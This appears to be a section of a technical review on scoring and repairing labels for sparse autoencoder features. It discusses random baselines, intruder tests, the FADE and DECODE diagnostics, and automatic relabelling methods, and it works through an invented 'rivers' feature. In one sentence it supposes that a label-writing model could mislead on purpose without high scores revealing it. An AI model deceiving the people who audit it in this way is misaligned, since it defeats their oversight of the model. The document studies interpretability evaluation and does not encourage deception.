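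Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They began with artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features, then looked for the learned direction closest to each true one.

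When every true direction was equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 closely. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9%. The team then made some directions far more common than others, as in real text. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them very common ones.

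These two figures are largely compatible because, with the frequencies the team chose, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all occurrences. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data from those directions alone. The directions it misses are the rare ones, though, and rare concepts are often what people want an SAE to find.

For real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the team compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

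- Frozen Decoder: the feature directions (the columns of V) stay at their random starting values.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting values has to stay at 0.8 or more.
- Frozen Encoder: the rows of W, which decide what each feature responds to, stay random.

GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 random features of each SAE, using up to 15 top examples per feature. It then tried to use each label to tell 50 passages that made the feature fire, at various strengths, from 50 random passages that did not. The Soft-Frozen Decoder version of one common SAE design scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. A perfect scorer would give those scores to labels with precisions of 76% and 80%, by the formula above. The Soft-Frozen versions also performed close to ordinary SAEs at classifying text with single features and at using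 features to change one fact about a city without changing others.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their strongest-looking evidence on label scores is weaker than it seems, because both decoder baselines could learn W and b, which determine when each feature fires. It isn't surprising that a learned encoder makes features fire in ways people can describe, even when the directions in V are random.

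"Near random" is also a generous description of the soft version. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point u can be

v = 0.8u + 0.6w

where w is any direction perpendicular to u, including one that training found useful. Its overlap with w is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02.

The Frozen Encoder is the fairest test of label scores because it alone holds fixed what the features respond to. It did much worse than the ordinary SAE, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for random projections, and enough to fill a page with convincing examples. Other teams can also use it as a baseline. A new SAE that scores 0.90 is more impressive if its own Frozen Encoder version scores 0.60 than if that version scores 0.85.

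The team describes its results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Some tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. Paulo and colleagues found clearly different intervention scores for a trained SAE and a randomly initialised one, with the largest gap under strong steering.

### What a high score is evidence for

A detection score of 90% on firings of all strengths is good evidence that the label describes most of the feature's firings in that corpus. If the test leaves out weak firings, the score supports that claim only for the strongest ones. The score gives little evidence that the feature fires wherever the label applies, and none that the feature changes the output or reflects something the model learned. Testing those three claims requires the searches for new inputs, the steering tests and the random baselines, respectively.

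Scores from different papers are seldom comparable, partly because they depend on the model doing the scoring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B, and smaller scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. An average can also leave out the hardest cases. In a sample of 10 million tokens, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features in one large SAE fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature active in fewer than 20 of their 50,000 fragments. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which model did the scoring, how the team sampled passages where the feature fired and passages where it didn't, and how many features had no score.

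All these methods also assume that the explainer is trying to describe the feature. A model that writes labels could mislead on purpose, and a high score would not rule that out.

### Scoring a feature without a label

A label may score low because the feature has no clear meaning or because the explainer described the feature badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid the second problem by leaving out the label. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a model sees four passages on which a feature fires and one intruder on which it doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. The firing tokens are highlighted, and so are random tokens in the intruder, so that it doesn't stand out. A random guess is right 20% of the time.

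The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs on a small language model and were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest firings. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Accuracy fell for weaker firings but stayed above chance, so weak firings are not all noise.

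The four firing passages always come from the same tenth of the activation range, so a feature with two meanings could still score 100%. If the stronger half of its firings were all about rivers and the weaker half all about banks, every set of four would share a clear topic.

A variant of the test helps close this gap. All five passages make the feature fire, but one comes from a different tenth of the range of firing strengths. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, nobody could find the intruder more often than chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak firing among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but found a strong firing among four weak ones only about 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be simple on-off detectors of one concept. We can't tell from this result whether the weak firings have a second meaning or are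 fainter cases of the first.

They also propose a test that needs less compute. It uses an embedding model to check whether the passages where a feature fires resemble one another more than they resemble passages where it doesn't. Its scores agreed with the human intruder scores about as well as a language model's did (0.78 against 0.75), but only after they trained the embedding model further on about 300 features. They chose features whose labels scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so label scores still influence this test indirectly.

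Scoring without labels is useful for comparing SAEs or for finding features that no label is likely to fit, but checking whether a particular label is right requires a test that includes the label. For example, a feature that fires only on financial banks could get a perfect intruder score even if it were labeled "rivers".

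## Finding which part failed and correcting the label

When a label scores poorly against a feature's behaviour, the fault can lie in the label, the feature or the test. The label may misdescribe a clear pattern, as when a feature fires on the word "exposure" but its label mentions hazards. The feature may have no single pattern, so no short label would fit it. The test may use texts that don't contain what the label names, or the scorer may misread the label. These faults need different repairs. A better label won't fix a feature that fires on unrelated inputs, and a faulty test can lead someone to discard a feature that works.

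### From the results of the checks to a repair

It is best to check the test first, because a faulty test can look like either of the other faults. A feature with a known meaning, such as one that a program can grade, should score high with its correct label and low with a label taken from an unrelated feature. The checker can also have a different model write or grade the texts. If that changes the result a lot, the result isn't a sound reason to change the label.

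Next, someone who hasn't seen the label reads random examples of the feature firing, drawn from every activation band, and writes down any patterns. The checker compares these patterns with the label, then runs tests with new inputs and steering.

| What the checks show | Likely fault | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The result depends on who writes or grades the texts | Test | Fix the test and leave the label alone |
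| The firings share one pattern, but the label names another | Label | Rewrite it |
| The firings fall into several clear patterns | Feature is polysemantic and the label incomplete | List each meaning with its share of firings |
| The firings share no pattern in any band | Feature | Discard it |
| The feature misses a recognisable part of what the label covers | Label is too broad | Narrow it |
| Another feature fires on the missed inputs, with no sensible boundary between the two | SAE | Use the features together, or retrain |
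| The firings fit, but steering has a different effect | Label covers only the inputs | Describe the effect separately |

A feature can show several of these results at once. A sample of 20 firings can miss a minor meaning, so a reader who finds no pattern in it should read more before discarding the feature.

Retraining the SAE is the most drastic repair because it replaces the whole dictionary. Every label has to be written and checked again, and many good features may not reappear, since features vary between training runs. Retraining isn't justified for one bad feature, but it might be if the same fault keeps appearing in a random sample of features.

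### Four measures that separate bad labels from bad features

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores between 0 and 1 and use the combination to locate the fault:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the label, and the score shows whether they activate the feature more strongly than random natural texts do.
- Responsiveness: a model rates natural texts 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the label. After dropping the 1s, the team checks whether the 2s activate the feature more strongly than the 0s.
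- Purity: on the same rated texts, the score shows whether strong activations occur only on texts that fit.
- Faithfulness: the score shows whether changing the feature makes the model's output fit the label more often.

Clarity and responsiveness both use

G = |2 × AUC − 1|

where AUC is the chance that a text that fits the label activates the feature more strongly than one that doesn't. The absolute value gives credit to neurons that express a concept through low activations. Suppose an SAE feature fires on a share r of the fitting texts and on almost none of the others. If ties count half, the AUC is r + (1 − r)/2, so G equals r. For a rarely active feature, clarity is therefore close to recall on texts that a model wrote.

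Purity is the average precision,

AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

where rⱼ and pⱼ are the recall and precision at the j-th cut-off. Faithfulness is

max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of outputs that fit the label with the feature at zero, and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength. If 4% of outputs mention a river with the feature at zero and 60% do at the best strength, the score is 0.58. Because this measure keeps only the best strength, a lucky result can raise it. It also doesn't check whether the steered text makes sense.

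Four of the team's examples show how the scores combine:

| What is wrong | Scores that are low |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but the label is "belt" | Clarity |
| The feature fires on "each" and on many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
| The label captures the main meaning of a polysemantic feature | Purity |
| The label is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

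The "belt" label is close enough to help someone recognise the feature's examples, but a model that writes about belts will seldom use the idiom. Low purity is harder to interpret because it appears in the other three examples and has more than one cause. Average precision also falls when the feature misses texts that fit the label. Even a feature with perfect precision scores only about 0.75 if it doesn't activate on a quarter of those texts. Someone who sees a low purity score still has to read the texts that strongly activate the feature but don't fit the label.

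A team can find out how much of the problem comes from labels by writing new ones and keeping the features fixed. On a Gemma-2-2B SAE with 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues raised average clarity from 0.43 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.57 with their own, and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. So at least some of the fault was in the old labels. However, the team had used FADE to improve its prompts, so it was partly optimizing for the measures that improved.

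With 65,000 features, clarity was lower for both sets of labels, at 0.29 and 0.46. The team suspects that finer concepts are harder to put into words. But features in larger dictionaries are also less reliable, as the sensitivity tests showed, and a feature that often fails to fire would lower clarity even if its label were perfect.

FADE also found faults that a single score had missed. For a set of Llama 3.1 neurons, the top 10% of labels by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than all the labels together, and their purity was worse.

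### Sorting 16,384 features by fault

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive system for diagnosing a whole dictionary, and tried it on an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, it shows 20 examples drawn from four levels of activation and labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each label has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score, which makes nine scores per feature. Experts assign every feature to one of five categories:

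- Well explained: the labels capture what the examples share.
- Missed syntax: the labels omit a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix.
- Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone.
- Noisy activation: the examples have no coherent pattern.
- Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept without a clear boundary.

The team blames the explainer for missed syntax and missed context, and the SAE for noise and splitting. It has no category for failures caused by a faulty test.

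Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on the task. They assigned final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features, and classifiers trained on their judgements categorised the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
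| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these totals, noise accounts for 84% to 89% of the failures, so better labels would help with only a small share of them. But each expert judged fewer than 1% of the features by hand, and only 18% to 24% of those were noisy. The hand-labelled features weren't a random sample, so neither figure is a good estimate of how common noisy features are.

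To measure the quality of the judgements, the team built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, categorised these features separately without seeing the experts' choices. The author then read the model's reasons and made the final decisions, so the reference set reflects one author's understanding of the categories, with help from a model, and is not an independent ground truth.

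Against this reference, a rule based on scores and fixed cut-offs recognised 84% of the well-explained features but only 10% of the noisy ones. It passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifiers' labels, caught 67% to 87% of the noisy features but recognised only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones. The rule was lenient, since it accepted an average score of 0.35 even though guessing gives 0.5 on each score. A stricter cut-off would probably have caught more noisy features but also rejected more good labels.

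The team summarised performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The classifiers' labels for other features scored only 0.23 to 0.29, below the scores-only rule's 0.36. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the classifiers, because the reference set contains many features that the system chose because they were ambiguous. Still, nearly all of the totals in the table come from these weak labels.

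Cohen's kappa between the experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones, and most of the totals depend on that boundary. Only 33 features had hand labels from more than one expert. Combining all three experts raised macro-F1 to 0.62, from about 0.40 for one expert's full session, mostly because hand labels replaced the classifiers' labels.

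Reading a suggested description before the examples can also mislead people. One expert read the description "missing" for feature 10361 first, found few matches in the examples, and marked the labels as needing revision. The expert then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words, and accepted the labels. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts formed their own hypothesis first and made no such reversals. This is weak evidence, but reading the examples first takes no extra work.

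Kim and colleagues propose repairs for each category but didn't test them. They also acknowledge that polysemantic features may need a separate category. Without one, an expert might classify a feature with two clear meanings as noise and conclude that the SAE needs retraining, when adding a second line to the label would be enough.

### A fault that appears only in pairs

Incoherent splitting is easy to miss because each feature can look fine on its own. In DECODE, feature 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 fires only on "state", so "References to 'state'" is an accurate label for it. Someone reading only feature 13143's examples would have no reason to suspect that "state" is an exception. The expert found the fault by reading both sets of examples side by side.

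It makes sense for a word as common as "state" to have its own feature, but it is arbitrary that the general "sta" feature then stops firing on it, much as in feature absorption. Rewriting either label would document this gap but not fix it. Someone who needs to detect all "sta" words has to use both features or train a different SAE.

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to compare by hand. DECODE narrows the search to pairs whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, a default that users can change. Someone checking a single feature can do the same by listing the features with the most similar directions and running the missed inputs through them.

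### Three ways to repair labels automatically

When the label is probably at fault, a team can try to improve it automatically. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, write five labels for each feature. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, have a language model test rival labels and revise them. SAEExplainer, by He and colleagues, is an explainer trained with the feature's own activations as the reward. All three report large gains, but the largest are on measures close to what each method was already optimising.

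| Method | Measure | Earlier labels | New labels | Was the measure also the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | AUC of the best of five labels | 0.64 | 0.85 | Yes, the same AUC picks the best label |
| PRISM | Average AUC of the five labels | 0.64 | 0.65 | No |
| SAGE | Texts written from the label activate the feature | 30% | 59% | Nearly, since the revisions use the same kind of test |
| SAGE | Correlation of simulated and real activations | 0.64 | 0.71 | No |
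| SAEExplainer | Texts written from the label activate the feature | 34% | 58% | Nearly, since training rewards high activations |
| SAEExplainer | A model matches the label to steered text | 69% | 76% | No |
| SAEExplainer | People pick the text that activates the feature | 62% | 87% | No |

The PRISM figures are for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The SAGE figures are averages over 12 layers in three models. The SAEExplainer figures, except the last, are for one layer of Llama 3.1.

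PRISM gives each feature several labels. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation, groups similar ones into five clusters, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster. To score a label, PRISM has a model write ten texts that fit it, then uses AUC to measure how well the feature's activations separate those texts from 1,000 random ones.

Having five attempts explains part of the gain. Labels borrowed from other features scored 0.52 on average but 0.65 when the best of five was used, so the baseline for PRISM's 0.85 is 0.65, not 0.5. PRISM still clearly beats it. With only one label per feature, PRISM scored 0.75, which suggests that its choice of excerpts or its explainer also helped. On SAE features from Gemma Scope, however, PRISM's best labels scored 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for labels that also used the feature's outputs.

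The same study shows that a label's score can depend heavily on which model writes the test texts. With the same features and labels, PRISM's best-of-five score fell from 0.85 to between 0.58 and 0.71 when other models wrote the texts. PRISM still ranked above the older labels each time, so the test can compare two sets of labels, but a score of 0.58 with one model doesn't show that a label is bad.

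The best-of-five score also doesn't show whether the labels cover all of the feature's firings. To test that, a checker would measure the share of randomly sampled firings that fit at least one label. PRISM could miss a second meaning that activates the feature only weakly, because it uses only the top 1% of excerpts. Clustering a random sample of firings would be a better way to find such a meaning.

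**Testing rival labels.** SAGE starts with four hypotheses based on a feature's ten top examples. For each one, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, receives the measured activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another text. This works well on labels that are too broad. Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting English contractions that end in "n't". Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, and SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". Another label mentioned locks in multithreaded code, and SAGE confirmed that the feature does not activate on a sentence about the lock on a door.

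The share of written texts that pushed the feature above half of its highest known activation rose from 30% to 59%. Since the revisions depend on similar texts, the much smaller gain in correlation, from 0.64 to 0.71, is better evidence that the labels describe the feature more accurately in general. Han and colleagues tested only ten features per layer.

SAEExplainer reads a feature's direction instead of its examples. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes six labels for each training feature, and another model writes four texts from each label. A label's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training makes SAEExplainer more likely to produce high-reward labels and less likely to produce similar labels that scored lower. The team repeats the process once.

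The table compares the new labels with Neuronpedia's defaults, which GPT-4o mini wrote. Compared with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new labels raised the share of activating texts only from 56% to 58%, and people's accuracy rose from 81% to 87%. The human result is the most useful because the explainer was not trained on it. However, the right answer was always a strongly activating text, and the alternative had no activation. The new labels also distinguish features better. Among pairs of features with very different directions, 3.7% had unusually similar labels, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia's defaults.

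The reward's drawback is that it favours whatever activates the feature most. When He and colleagues let the explainer propose more labels per feature, its texts activated the features more often but its labels matched steered outputs less well. They acknowledge that maximising activation loses some of the broader meaning. In one case, a text about films with "Hates" in the title reached an activation of 12.44, while the previous highest recorded for that feature was 2.97. The text identifies a strong trigger but gives little information about what ordinarily activates the feature.

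### Repairing the rivers label

The invented "rivers" feature fires on 300 tokens about rivers, 500 about financial banks and 200 with no pattern. Its label scores about 100% on top firings but 65% on random ones. The high score comes from testing only the top firings, so the checker should use the lower one.

A random sample of firings suggests two meanings, rivers and finance, but the word "bank" could explain both. Testing the feature on sentences about a river's bank, a blood bank, the Danube and a mortgage lender would help to show which explanation is right. If the feature fires on the word "bank" in all contexts but not on the Danube, the explainer has missed a spelling pattern, and the label should be "the word 'bank'". If it fires on the Danube and on "mortgage lender" but not on the blood bank, the two meanings are real.

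In that case, a new label could be "rivers or financial banks". Its precision is 800 / 1,000, or 80%, up from 30%, and the checker should confirm this on firings not used to write the label. Recall may get worse. If the corpus contains 5,000 tokens about financial banks, the feature fires on only 10% of them, so recall for the combined label is 800 / 5,400, or about 15%, compared with 75% for rivers alone. Because a single figure would not show this difference, the page should report recall separately for each meaning.

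The next step is to examine the 100 river tokens that the feature missed. If they are all the word "Nile" and another feature fires on them, the label should note the exception and link to that feature. In the steering runs, the checker counted only mentions of rivers. Counting mentions of banks in the same outputs would show whether the second meaning affects what the model writes, without requiring new runs.

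The corrected entry might read: "Rivers, except the Nile: 30% of firings, mostly strong. Financial banks: 50%, mostly weak, and misses most mentions. No known pattern: 20%." Correcting the label doesn't make the feature fire on the tokens it misses, so someone who needs to detect every mention of a river would still need another detector.
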